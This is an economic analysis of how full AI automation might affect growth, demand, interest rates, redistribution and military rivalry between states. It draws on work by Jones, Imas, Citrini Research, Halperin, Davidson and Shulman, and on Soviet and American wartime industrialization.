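Jones mainly objects that growth in one part of the economy makes that part matter less. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Partly because of such machines, corn is cheap, and agriculture has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent. The cost of computing has also fallen sharply, but the economy as a whole hasn't grown faster. People spend a growing share of their money on things that are still hard to provide, such as getting across town or treating a broken leg. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease.

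More machines do not always help with those things. Self-driving cars can replace drivers, but a thousand times as many cars would not get anyone to work a thousand times faster, and the extra traffic would probably slow people down. Someone would have to invent a new way to travel. Jones expects invention to have bottlenecks too, because scientists need experiments to test their theories. An AI that needed a bigger particle collider might have to wait years for one.

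How much this matters depends on how easily people can replace one kind of good with another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose people spend a share m of their money on things that never improve, while everything else becomes unlimited. If σ is below 1, their living standard can rise at most by a factor of

(1/m)^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. That corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. Davidson used two-thirds, which he considered a standard value, and found that output would rise fourfold. The gap between them becomes enormous when fewer things are stuck:

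| Share of spending on things that never improve | σ = 0.37 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 3.9 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 15 times | 10,000 times |

Full automation removes most of the obstacles that Jones had in mind in 2021, because machines can do plumbing and surgery, not only arithmetic. The remaining obstacles are good locations, time spent travelling or waiting, and company or performances that people want only from other people. If these things make up a tenth of what people value, the improvement given by the formula ranges from comfortable to enormous, depending on σ. Both columns show limits on how much better off the machines can make people, not on how many machines the owners can build.

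### Growth in things and growth in GDP

An economy could produce far more things without much growth in real GDP, the standard measure of output after removing inflation. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods and services, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods, whose output grows 60% a year, and half on services, whose output grows 2%. GDP then grows 31%. If manufactured goods later become so cheap that people spend only 5% of their money on them, GDP grows 4.9%, even though the output of manufactured goods still grows 60% a year.

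Trammell points out that this could happen even after full automation. At any given time, people would spend most of their money on products that were still fairly new and hard to make, and slow growth in those would hold down the average. Trammell doubts that GDP growth would stay near today's rate indefinitely, but thinks it could plausibly remain modest for a while as the world became unrecognisable.

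Reinvestment makes it less likely that GDP would grow slowly during an industrial explosion. Machines that owners buy for their factories count toward GDP. If owners invest half of their income, machines make up half of GDP, no matter how cheap each one is. If the number of machines then grew by 40% a year and consumption did not grow, GDP would still grow by 20%. So GDP can grow slowly only if investment takes a small share of spending. That could happen if machines became so cheap that owners could double their stock with a small part of their income and spend the rest on beachfront land and live concerts.

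Real GDP can also depend on the order in which output and the distribution of wealth change. Suppose one group of people spends 80% of its money on music and 20% on food, another does the reverse, and the output of both goods rises tenfold. Real GDP rises 40-fold if each good becomes abundant while the group that prefers it holds all the money, but only 2.5-fold if each becomes abundant while the other group does. In both cases, the economy can start and end with the same goods, people and distribution of wealth. Trammell says measured growth could be any number unless everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good at every level of wealth.

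Binder measures physical output because converting it into GDP relies on prices, which an industrial explosion would upend, and because the number of drones, houses and power stations is a better guide to military strength and material abundance. Adding up different physical goods normally requires prices too, but once the economy has settled at its maximum growth rate, every industry grows equally fast, so the weight given to each good doesn't affect measured growth.

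### The version of the objection that survives

The need for final buyers would not stop fast growth from starting, but it could limit how long it lasted. Property owners would have to keep wanting more of what factories can make, and growth this fast could satisfy any fixed set of wants within a decade or two. After that, physical expansion would depend on new goods that take a lot of material, or on owners whose aims have no limit.

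The slowdown would hit machine builders hardest. In the three-year example, 60% of output goes into machines because consumption grows by 30% a year. If the owners had almost everything they wanted and needed consumption to grow by only 10% a year, they could invest just 20% of output. Machine builders would lose two-thirds of their orders, and consumers would have little reason to buy enough to make up for the lost demand. Owners who saw this coming would stop adding machine plants early, so growth would slow while many wants were still unmet.

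## Could lost wages cause a shortage of demand?

If automation took away the wages people spend, demand could also fall short much earlier, while most people still wanted a great deal. Factories would then stand idle because the people who wanted their products had no money to buy them.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 60 and consume 95% of it, and owners receive 40 and consume 40% of it. Together they consume 73 units, and companies and the government buy the other 27. Machines then replace some workers, and 20 units of income move from wages to profits. Workers consume 19 units less and owners 8 more, so consumption falls by 11. Output stays at 100 only if investment or public spending rises by 11.

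If neither rises, output falls by much more than 11 units. Shops that sell less order less and cut their staff's hours, and the people who lose that income spend less in turn. With income divided in the new way, each lost unit of income reduces consumption by 0.62 units, so the total loss is 11/(1 − 0.62), or about 29 units.

| | Before | After, if investment and public spending rise by 11 | After, if they stay the same |
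|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 60 | 40 | 28 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 60 | 43 |
| Consumption | 73 | 62 | 44 |
| Investment and public spending | 27 | 38 | 27 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 71 |

In the last column, owners try to save more, but the income that households don't consume ends up at 27 units, where it started. Economists call this the paradox of thrift. Someone who puts $100 in the bank instead of spending it in a restaurant helps to build a factory only if somebody else borrows the money to build one. Otherwise the restaurant loses $100 of income, and total saving doesn't rise. The owners now receive 60% of all income, but that is only 3 units more than they had before.

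### When the owners have enough and the workers have no pay

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas examines when automation would cause such a slump. Imas starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing, the fishers pick coconuts instead, and cheap fish may leave everyone better off. When machines also pick the coconuts, the workers earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The machines could supply 10,000 units a day, but only the owners can pay, and they want only 200.

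The model behind this story depends on several conditions holding at once. The first is that labour's share of income collapses, from 60% to 5% in Imas's example. Telephone operators who lost their jobs could find others, but if AI took over most kinds of work within a short time, people would have few other jobs to move to. One reader objected that wages would survive because somebody has to make the coconut harvesters. That is a good objection to the story as told, but under full automation machines make the harvesters too.

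The argument also requires owners to spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. Imas sets this share, called the marginal propensity to consume, at 90% for workers and 20% for owners. This part of the argument resembles *Indebted Demand* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2021), in which the rich save a larger share of their lifetime income and lend those savings to everyone else. The loans support spending at first, but the borrowers later have to cut back to pay the interest, and the rich spend only part of the interest they receive. Interest rates have to keep falling to make up for the lost spending. Mian and colleagues estimate that, in the United States, the richest 1% financed 30% of the rise in the net household debt of the bottom 90% between 1982 and 2007.

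Two details limit how far this theory supports Imas. First, the rich must save a larger share of a lasting increase in income than other people do. A difference in how people treat a one-off payment is not enough to produce the result. Second, the stock of income-producing assets in the basic model is fixed, so savers can only lend. We therefore can't use the theory to predict what they would do if they could order robot factories.

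The next condition is that people soon have enough. Here Imas draws on the economist Luis Garicano, who used the example of artificial light. Its real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody wanted 40,000 times as much of it. In Imas's model, people buy a certain amount whatever their income. When AI lowers prices by 30%, this baseline consumption rises only from 38 units to 40. Output is then

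output = baseline consumption / (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

Before automation, the average propensity to consume is 0.62, and output is 38/0.38 = 100. After automation, the propensity falls to 0.235 because most income goes to owners, and output is 40/0.765, or about 52.

Imas suggests that labour's share would have to fall a long way before output shrank. But that depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. If baseline consumption grows by a factor g, output with these numbers falls whenever labour's share drops below (0.8 − 0.38g)/0.7:

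| Rise in baseline consumption | Output falls if labour's share drops below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |
| 111% or more | never |

With the 5% rise in the example, labour's share would only have to fall from 60% to 57%. If people doubled their baseline consumption, labour's share would have to fall almost to zero. So most of the disagreement is about satiation, which would take at least several years of rapid growth to reach. The example of light is also weaker than it looks. A reader who checked the figures replied that each person uses about 13,000 times as much light as in 1800. If so, light use has grown that much even though people spend only about a third as much on it as before.

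Finally, lost wages cause a shortage of demand only if the owners' savings do not turn into investment. Imas first assumes no investment, then adds it in a second version, where it starts at 15% of output. To keep output at 100 after wages collapse, companies would have to invest more than half of it. Imas considers this unrealistic unless many more investments become profitable, and finds that output falls to about 37. That figure follows if companies keep investing only 15% of output as it shrinks.

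Full automation would supply the missing investments. At a return of 60%, owners with ordinary preferences would want to invest between half and three-quarters of their income, which is roughly the share needed to sustain demand in Imas's economy. The slump is therefore more plausible if AI replaces office workers while factories still need people, because wages would disappear before owners could invest in robots at such high returns.

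Imas doesn't expect the economy to shrink either, because that would require every condition to hold while governments did nothing. In a later interview, Empiricrafting's *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Imas contrasts this with the 2008 financial crisis, when people discovered that assets they had counted on were worth little. An economy that has just become far more productive has more means to solve its problems.

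### A slump with "no natural brake"

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a darker story, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah. It is a fictional memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction.

In the story, companies use AI to replace office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The people who lose their jobs spend less. Companies that sell to them lose revenue, so they cut costs by replacing more staff, which gets easier as AI improves. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake", because AI, the cause of the layoffs, keeps improving. In an ordinary recession, companies that have built too much stop building, interest rates fall and building eventually recovers.

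Even when sales fall, companies keep buying AI because it costs less than the employees it replaces. In Citrini's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

Well-paid people live on their savings for two or three quarters after losing their jobs, so the official data don't show the damage until the downturn is well under way. Some take worse jobs. A product manager who used to earn $180,000, for example, now earns $45,000 driving for Uber. The extra competition lowers the wages of people already doing that work. The crisis then spreads to lenders. Software companies default on loans that life insurers helped to finance, and banks begin to worry about mortgages that were sound when they made them.

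Shares in several companies that Citrini had named as victims fell soon after the essay was published. In a forum discussion also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, one reader noted that American Express was down 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% and Mastercard 5.8% on a day when the S&P 500 was down about 1%. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

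The economist Basil Halperin, who worked with Chow and Mazlish on AI and interest rates, explained in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that output equals income. When a company sells something, somebody must have bought it, and the money must go to somebody. This is a strong objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. The $15 million that the company in the example no longer spends on wages and AI becomes profit, which its owners can spend or invest.

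But the objection doesn't rule out a slump. In the first example, income equals output both at 100 and at 71. If the owners neither spend nor invest their profits, other companies lose sales, and output and income fall together. Much of Citrini's story would also hold without the phrase "Ghost GDP", because its economy goes into recession in 2027. Halperin's stronger point is that a central bank would cause excess unemployment of this kind if it kept interest rates too high. So the slump would last only if investors, central banks and governments all failed to restore demand.

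### Would the savings go into factories?

In Binder's account of the first years of full automation, investors bid up the prices of physical goods, idle factories restart, and more people may work in factories while the boom lasts. This is almost the reverse of Citrini's story. In the opening example, companies would eagerly spend the extra 11 units on machines.

Machine builders might not be able to deliver all the machines that companies order. Suppose companies order 11 more units of machinery, but the builders can produce only 5 more in the first year. The rest of the money pushes up the price of machines. Total spending has not fallen, but output has dropped by 6 units, because consumer industries have cut production by 11 while machine builders have added only 5. Waiters and accountants would lose their jobs while toolmakers worked overtime. So Binder and Citrini could both be right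 for a while, about different industries. How bad the slump got would depend partly on how many of the laid-off workers the machine builders could train.

The economist Anton Korinek expects a similar delay in consumer industries. In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), he says that the economy eventually produces whatever the people with income want to buy. If most income went to a few multi-trillionaires, production would have to shift toward their tastes, which would take time. Korinek therefore thinks a recession is possible if many people lose their jobs before most of the productivity gains arrive. But the gains might come first, and nobody knows which is more likely.

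Companies could also invest less if they expected weaker sales. American companies need net investment of about 6% of output to keep up with sales that grow by 2% a year, but none if they expect sales to stay flat. If consumer spending fell, companies could cancel new shops and warehouses, reducing demand by a similar amount again.

Weak sales would do less to discourage companies from replacing workers. A $30,000 robot that saves $260,000 a year in wages is worth buying even if the company expects to sell a fifth less. But once a company has replaced its workers, its owners will buy more robots only if they have a reason to expand. In an automated economy, that reason would largely be demand from other owners, who buy steel, power and machines for their own factories. If each owner expected the others to stop ordering, each would stop too, and a factory that could have earned 60% would stand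 idle. This is unlikely at the start of a boom, because the first robots are so profitable. The danger is greater later, when returns are lower and machine builders depend on one another for most of their sales.

### Lower interest rates and falling prices

Central banks usually respond to weak spending by lowering interest rates, which makes saving less attractive and borrowing cheaper. They have to bring the real interest rate down to the natural rate, at which people would buy everything the economy can produce. They can't do this if the natural rate is lower than any rate they can set. Nominal rates can't go far below zero, because people can hold cash, which pays zero. With inflation at 2%, the lowest possible real rate is therefore roughly −2%.

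Imas's slump and what Mian and colleagues call a debt trap both depend on this floor. In the debt-trap model, cheap loans produce a temporary boom. Then borrowers must repay the loans, and the natural rate ends up lower than before. If rich savers hold enough of the income, the economy can stay stuck at the floor.

Full automation would probably keep the natural rate well above zero, because companies would compete for money to build factories. Halperin therefore warns that a central bank could cause inflation by failing to raise rates as the natural rate rose, or unemployment by raising them too far.

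The floor could still matter if owners feared losing nearly everything. In an earlier example, factories returned 60% a year on average but had a 5% chance of losing nearly all their value, and an owner would have accepted a safe return of −6%. If cash returned −2%, that owner would rather hold some cash than put everything into factories. Spending could then fall short even though factories were very profitable on average, and lower interest rates could not fix it.

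Falling prices might help instead, because a worker whose savings buy twice as much can consume more without earning anything. One participant in the forum discussion thought that anybody with a few years of savings and no large debts would be very comfortable, while another asked what would happen to people with no savings. Debts don't shrink when prices fall. If prices halve, someone who owes $300,000 owes twice as much in terms of food and clothing, and may have lost their salary as well. If many borrowers default, their lenders lose money too.

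Halperin nevertheless thinks central banks should let prices fall when productivity rises. In a model he developed with Daniele Caratelli, companies pay a small cost whenever they change a price. Suppose one of 100 companies learns to make its product more cheaply and cuts its price. If the central bank keeps the average price stable, the other 99 have to raise their prices to offset the cut. Less is wasted if only the one company changes its price. The central bank can achieve this by stabilising total spending, so that prices fall as output rises.

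This rule would deal directly with Citrini's slump, because the central bank would respond to the fall in total spending even if cheap AI made prices hard to interpret. But if the economy doubled every two years, the spending target would have to grow too. If total spending stayed constant, prices would fall by 29% a year and cash would gain 41% a year in buying power. Owners would then build factories only if they expected a better return than they would get from holding cash, after allowing for the risk.

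Citrini argues that lower interest rates could repair the banks but could not make an office worker worth $180,000 a year when an AI does the same work for $200 a month. That is true, but it concerns who receives the income, not total spending, which central banks can try to keep up. Halperin considers who receives the income a job for governments.

### Giving people money to spend

In the opening example, the government could make up the missing 11 units by buying 11 units of goods and services. If it borrowed from owners and gave the money to workers, it would need to transfer 11.6 units, because workers save a little. If it taxed owners instead, it would need to transfer all 20 units that had moved from workers to owners, because the tax would also reduce owners' consumption by 8.

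Government borrowing uses money that owners were not going to spend, but the government then owes them interest. Mian and colleagues find that if some of the taxes that pay the interest fall on the people who spend most, demand eventually becomes weaker than it was before the borrowing. Taxing wealth doesn't have this effect, and in their model it can lift the economy out of the trap permanently.

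A government that depends on taxing wages could also run short of money. In Citrini's story, federal revenue falls 12% below forecasts just as more people need help, and Congress argues over how to respond. Shah has since proposed taxing windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). Sending out the money would be comparatively easy. One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that the US tax authority has payment details for much of the population and made similar payments during the Covid pandemic. The same person thought finding the political will would be hard, and that even a 95% chance of the right response would leave a 5% chance of disaster.

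Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund, which would own shares in companies and pay every citizen a dividend, much as the Alaska Permanent Fund does. People would not be allowed to sell their stakes, so they would still have some capital if they lost their wages. The dividends would support spending, and the fund could reinvest the rest of its income. Imas thinks such a fund would discourage investment less than a tax would. That may be true once the fund owns its shares, but existing owners still pay if the government buys those shares with tax revenue or makes companies issue new ones to the fund. A government that started the fund before wages collapsed could spread that cost over many years.

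### What American data show in 2026

Labour's share of American income began to fall long before the present AI boom. Citrini Research put it at 64% of output in 1974 and 56% in 2024, and blamed globalisation, automation and workers' weakening bargaining power. At that pace, the 20-point shift in the opening example would take over a century. In Citrini's story, the share drops to 46% by 2028. At the end of the essay, Citrini returned to February 2026 and said the spiral had not yet begun.

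One way to check for a slump since then is to see whether total saving has risen. According to the paradox of thrift, it would not rise if owners tried to save more and nobody invested more. American gross saving rose from about $5.2 trillion in 2025 to a yearly rate of $6.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Some of the increase may have replaced money from abroad instead of paying for extra investment.

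Investment in AI is large enough to offset the fall in consumption from a considerable loss of wages. One percent of US output is about $310 billion. If that much income moved from workers to owners with the spending habits in the opening example, consumption would fall by about $170 billion. The five largest builders of AI infrastructure spent $381 billion in 2025. If they spend $755 billion in 2026, as in the forecast given earlier, the increase will offset a shift of a little over two percent of output. The true figure is lower because some of the money buys equipment from abroad.

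Interest rates have not followed Citrini's story either. In that story, the yield on ten-year government bonds starts to fall from 4.3% in autumn 2026 and reaches 3.2% four months later. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% on 31 March, the highest in 20 or 25 years, and real yields were still close to 3% in early December. Government borrowing may explain much of why rates are high, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they don't suggest that savers are struggling to find borrowers.

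So far, the United States looks more like an economy where investment is absorbing the owners' profits than one short of demand. It is too early to test Binder's forecast, because the investment boom is in data centres, and robots can't yet staff the factories that investors would need to build.

This pattern leaves the economy dependent on a few companies. If the five builders cut their spending to its 2024 level, they would remove about $530 billion of demand, some of it for foreign equipment. Consumer spending would fall by the same amount if three percent of national income moved from workers to owners and nobody invested it.

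## How would governments and military rivalry change the pace?

A government could fill such a gap in demand by ordering factories or tanks itself. It might also want the economy to grow faster than its owners and citizens want it to. Most people can accept ending up poorer than neighbours who reinvest more, but a country that reinvests less than a hostile neighbour might end up unable to defend itself.

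### How a gap in saving becomes a gap in power

Binder gives the example of two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and grows at 0.80, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years the first country has grown by a factor of e^1.6, or 5.0, and the second by e^0.8, or 2.2, so the first produces 2.2 times as much. After six years it produces 11 times as much, and could spend more on weapons than its rival's entire output by using a tenth of its own.

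Smaller differences in saving take longer to matter. If the countries saved 60% and 50%, the one saving more would need almost nine years to become twice as large. A head start matters more. At a growth rate of 0.80, starting one year earlier gives the same 2.2-fold lead as saving twice as much for two years. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

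The example also assumes that both economies are already automated. In the first years, while machine builders are still scarce, extra saving would give a country much less of a lead.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, says in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that automated industry could eventually make small autonomous drones by the trillion, hundreds or thousands for every person on Earth. A country could build thousands of interceptors for each of its rival's missiles, and send tiny drones to find and sabotage the rival's nuclear weapons on the ground. Shulman thinks a country one or two years behind might then lose a war without inflicting serious losses on its opponent.

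The leading country might be able to claim more resources without fighting, since most sunlight falls on oceans and Antarctica, and no state owns the asteroids. Shulman points out that if robots doubled in number every month, a country with a year's lead would have 4,096 times as many as its rivals, enough to occupy the best sites in space before anyone else arrived. But at Binder's pace of roughly one doubling a year, the same lead would mean only twice as many robots, and latecomers would still find plenty to claim.

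Tom Davidson considers a different way to pull ahead in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In Binder's calculations, countries that save the same share keep the same relative size. In Davidson's, growth speeds up as an economy expands, so the bigger country also grows faster:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is initial output, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. Suppose one country produces 60 units and another 40, and k is 0.01, so their initial growth rates are 60% and 40% a year. After 18 months they produce 600 and 100 units, and the larger country's share has risen from 60% to 86%, although both save the same share of income. The equation breaks down two months later, when the larger country's predicted output becomes infinite.

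### Trade, foreign owners and copied machines

Countries that trade with one another grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries formed one trading bloc, they would start three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would need over half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce over half of world output.

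A bloc that stopped trading with the rest of the world would lose output at first, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines output everywhere falling to a third of its previous level. That would be a catastrophe today, but an economy that doubles every year would make up the loss in 19 months.

Copying is a greater obstacle, and the one Davidson finds most convincing. If the United States led in AI, its companies would compete to sell advice to, say, German manufacturers, whose workers and machines would then build robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid sales that its companies wanted to make. Davidson therefore thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. The most likely form of that effort is a group of allies extending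 today's export controls on AI chips.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected copying to become harder once AIs did all the research, because no human employees would be left to leak secrets or spy. On that view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everybody else, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Foreign investment also weakens the link between saving and power. In Binder's example, suppose two rival countries each have $100 of capital and earn $80 a year. The first saves half its income and adds $40 of machines, while the second saves all of it and adds $80. If the second country's investors put $20 of their $80 into the first, each country gains $60 of machines and their production stays equal. The second country's citizens would own more and more of the first country's factories, but the first country's government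 could seize them in a war. A government that expected a war would therefore try to keep its citizens' savings at home, and where they invested might matter as much to the balance of power as how much they saved.

### Attacking before the gap widens

Davidson leaves out the possibility that countries would use force to stop a rival from pulling ahead. In Binder's example, the country that saves half loses a third of its relative strength every year. If its leaders expect to lose a confrontation later, they have a reason to start one now. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, suggested that rivals might see a rush into automated growth as almost a hostile act.

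Nuclear weapons make such an attack extremely dangerous, and they also reduce the power that a country gets from having a larger economy. During the Cold War, the Soviet economy was perhaps half the size of the American one, yet the Soviet Union remained a military equal by giving its forces a much larger share of output. North Korea deters far richer countries with a few dozen warheads. Producing 2.2 times as much as a nuclear-armed rival would not let a country dictate terms to that rival.

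Shulman's argument that deterrence would fail depends on an enormous number of interceptors and drones, which even a fast-growing economy would need years to build. The leaders of the country falling behind would see this coming, and would be most tempted to strike when their missiles still worked but seemed likely to become useless within a year or two. The leading country could reduce that temptation by growing more slowly or sharing its technology, but either choice would conflict with the aim of staying ahead.

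### Which governments could hold consumption down?

Voters may object to giving up consumption to build factories, so dictatorships might seem better placed to compete. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to develop AGI and still win the race to build industry.

*Regimes and Industrialization* (Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen, 2020) tests the link between autocracy and industry with data on most countries over 200 years, including railway freight, energy use, and iron and steel production. It concludes that industrialization is one of the few areas where autocracies may have a significant advantage. Autocrats are more likely than elected leaders to lose office after losing a war, so they have more reason to build the industries that supply an army. They can also reward a narrow circle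 of supporters with subsidies, and seize land instead of negotiating with thousands of owners.

The evidence on saving is weaker. Earlier research reviewed by Gerring and colleagues found that autocracies save more on average and rely more on physical investment for growth, but the results were not entirely robust. Even a large difference in saving would take years to have a large effect on relative size. If the maximum growth rate is 0.79 a year before construction delays, and capital takes half a year on average to come into use, an autocracy that saves 70% grows at 0.44 a year and a democracy that saves 50% grows at 0.33. The autocracy then needs over six years to double its size relative to the democracy. If the autocracy can also build a factory in six months while the democracy takes two years, the rates are 0.49 and 0.29, and this doubling takes three and a half years.

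A government that holds down consumption also has to deal with the anger this causes. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that acts for the owners of capital while workers decide whether to revolt. A revolt is more likely to succeed when more income goes to capital, and the owners lose everything if it does. Individual companies ignore this danger when they install machines. If the state has no other way to keep the peace, it limits automation below the level that companies would choose. Rulers have blocked labor-saving inventions before. The Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly refused to use an invention for moving heavy columns cheaply because he had to feed the poor, and Elizabeth I turned away the inventor of a knitting machine for a similar reason.

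The state can instead win workers over with public services, or repress them. In the model, repression costs a fixed share of output, while the cost of winning workers over rises with machines' share of income. If repression always cost 10% of output, and the public services needed to prevent a revolt cost 5% today and 20% under near-complete automation, the state would start with services and later switch to repression. It would then let automation go further. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the state ends up repressing workers unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, capital owners become more willing to support a coup as their capital grows.

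This conclusion depends on workers comparing their income with the owners'. Shulman points out that many governments already redistribute a large part of output, and that if they kept doing so while output rose a hundredfold, people without wages would be far richer than they are now. People who cared mainly about their own standard of living would have little reason to revolt, and a democracy could reinvest a great deal without losing voters' support. This would be harder in the first few years, before there was much extra output to share.

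### Factories or weapons?

Military rivalry does not necessarily raise reinvestment, because weapons, unlike machine tools, do not make more machines. National accounts now count many weapons as government investment, but in analyzing growth they belong with consumption, as do cathedrals and giant telescopes.

Suppose a country expects a war in exactly five years. Its economy can grow at a rate of 0.6 a year, nothing wears out, and its factories can switch between making machines and making arms. If it makes arms from the start, each unit of initial capital yields 0.6 units of arms a year, or 3.0 by the time the war begins. If it first builds factories and makes arms only for the last τ years, it has

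arms = 0.6τ × e^(0.6(5 − τ))

The total is largest, at e² or 7.4 units, when τ is 1/0.6 years, or 20 months. A factory produces arms worth 60% of its own cost each year, so it takes 20 months to produce arms worth its full cost. The switch comes when a new factory would no longer have time to do this.

Building factories first more than doubles the arsenal, but leaves the country with no new weapons for three years and four months. The table shows the arsenal it would have if the war came early. In the last column, the country divides its output equally between factories and arms throughout.

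| War begins after | Factories first | Arms throughout | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 years | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 years | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 years | 7.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

For the first three years and ten months, a rival that makes arms throughout has the larger arsenal and can see that its advantage will soon disappear. The best plan for a war in five years therefore makes an earlier war more likely.

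How much an uncertain war date matters depends on what the government fears. If it only wants the largest expected arsenal when war begins, a small risk of an early war hardly changes the plan. Suppose war is certain by year five. If the chance of war each year before then is 18%, the government should build factories for three years and then switch to arms. At 39% it should switch after 17 months, and above about 43% it should make arms from the first day. But few governments would accept being defenceless for three years to get a larger expected arsenal. A country with nuclear weapons that it trusts can build factories for longer, because it already has something to deter an early attack. If the other side's drones and interceptors threatened those weapons, it would need conventional arms sooner, and its economy would grow more slowly.

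Switching production also takes time. If the factories stood idle for six months while engineers retooled them, the country should stop building factories six months earlier, and its arsenal would be 5.5 units instead of 7.4. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach full production until 1944. Robots that can learn a new task from software might shorten the delay, though they would still need different tools and materials.

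### Soviet industrialization

The Soviet Union tried something close to building factories first. In 1928, the Soviet economist Grigory Feldman published a growth model in which the crucial decision is how to divide new machines between plants that make machines and plants that make consumer goods. The blog Nintil summarizes it as investing in capital goods now to have more consumer goods later.

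Suppose an economy produces $90 of consumer goods and $10 of machines a year, every $2 of capital yields $1 of output a year, and nothing wears out. Yearly consumption then depends on the share of new machines that the planners send to machine plants:

| Share sent to machine plants | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 | $116 | $148 | $191 |
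| 50% | $90 | $115 | $202 | $505 |
| 80% | $90 | $106 | $224 | $1,096 |

Consumption never falls in any row. Planners who favour heavy industry ask people to wait for it to rise, and with a share of 50% the wait is only about five years.

Soviet investment roughly doubled as a share of output, according to VoxEU's *Stalin and Soviet industrialisation*. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that output per person rose by 80% between 1928 and 1940, while electricity production grew ninefold and machine tool production twentyfold. The share of workers in farming fell from 74% to 54%.

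Feldman's model showed smooth growth, but the Soviet state forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for imports, and millions starved. Economists still disagree about whether industrial growth required this. Allen argues in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* that industry would have grown almost as fast without collectivization, and that planning brought fast growth and rising consumption per person even in the 1930s. Allen ranks the Soviet Union just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century.

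Allen's case rests partly on simulations. Allen (1997), in *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development*, modelled the years 1928–40 to separate the effects of collectivization, the emphasis on heavy industry, and soft budgets, which let state firms keep hiring while losing money. In later simulations based on Feldman's model, Allen found that consumption could rise under a strategy centred on heavy industry.

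Critics answer that the verdict on collectivization depends on Allen's assumptions about farming. In the simulation without collective farms, farm output grows steadily. It is 51% higher than with collective farms at one point, and still 16% higher in 1939. Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* describes Cheremukhin and Golosov's group as far less positive than Allen about the whole period. VoxEU also cautions that Stalin's policies may not have caused the rise in investment and output, since Russia might have industrialized anyway.

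The new factories did produce weapons. Defence rose from roughly 2% of Soviet output in 1928 to about 17% in 1940, and plants built to make tractors in Stalingrad, Kharkov and Chelyabinsk made tanks. By the table's logic, the Soviet Union was better equipped for the war that came 13 years after it began building these factories than it would have been for a war after three.

Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich find in *New Russian Economic History* that Russia has lagged well behind advanced economies throughout its history. Soviet growth slowed in the 1960s and dropped sharply after 1970, partly because the country had fewer underemployed farm workers left to staff new plants. An automated economy would not run out of workers in this way, so the Soviet case is better evidence about what a government can force people to give up than about how long growth would last.

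### American war production

The United States chose to build weapons in the 1940s because it was already at war. Military spending rose from about 2% of output in 1940 to around 40% in 1944. Annual production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 to about 96,000 over the same period, doubling every year on average.

Much of the wartime military buildup came at the expense of private investment, which fell from about 15% of output in 1941 to about 4% in 1943 as the government took the steel and machinery that would have gone into houses and civilian plants. The government also financed many new factories, but most of them were for war goods. Total household consumption dipped in 1942 and recovered the following year. The statistics probably overstate how well households did in those years, because price controls hid some inflation and people couldn't buy new cars.

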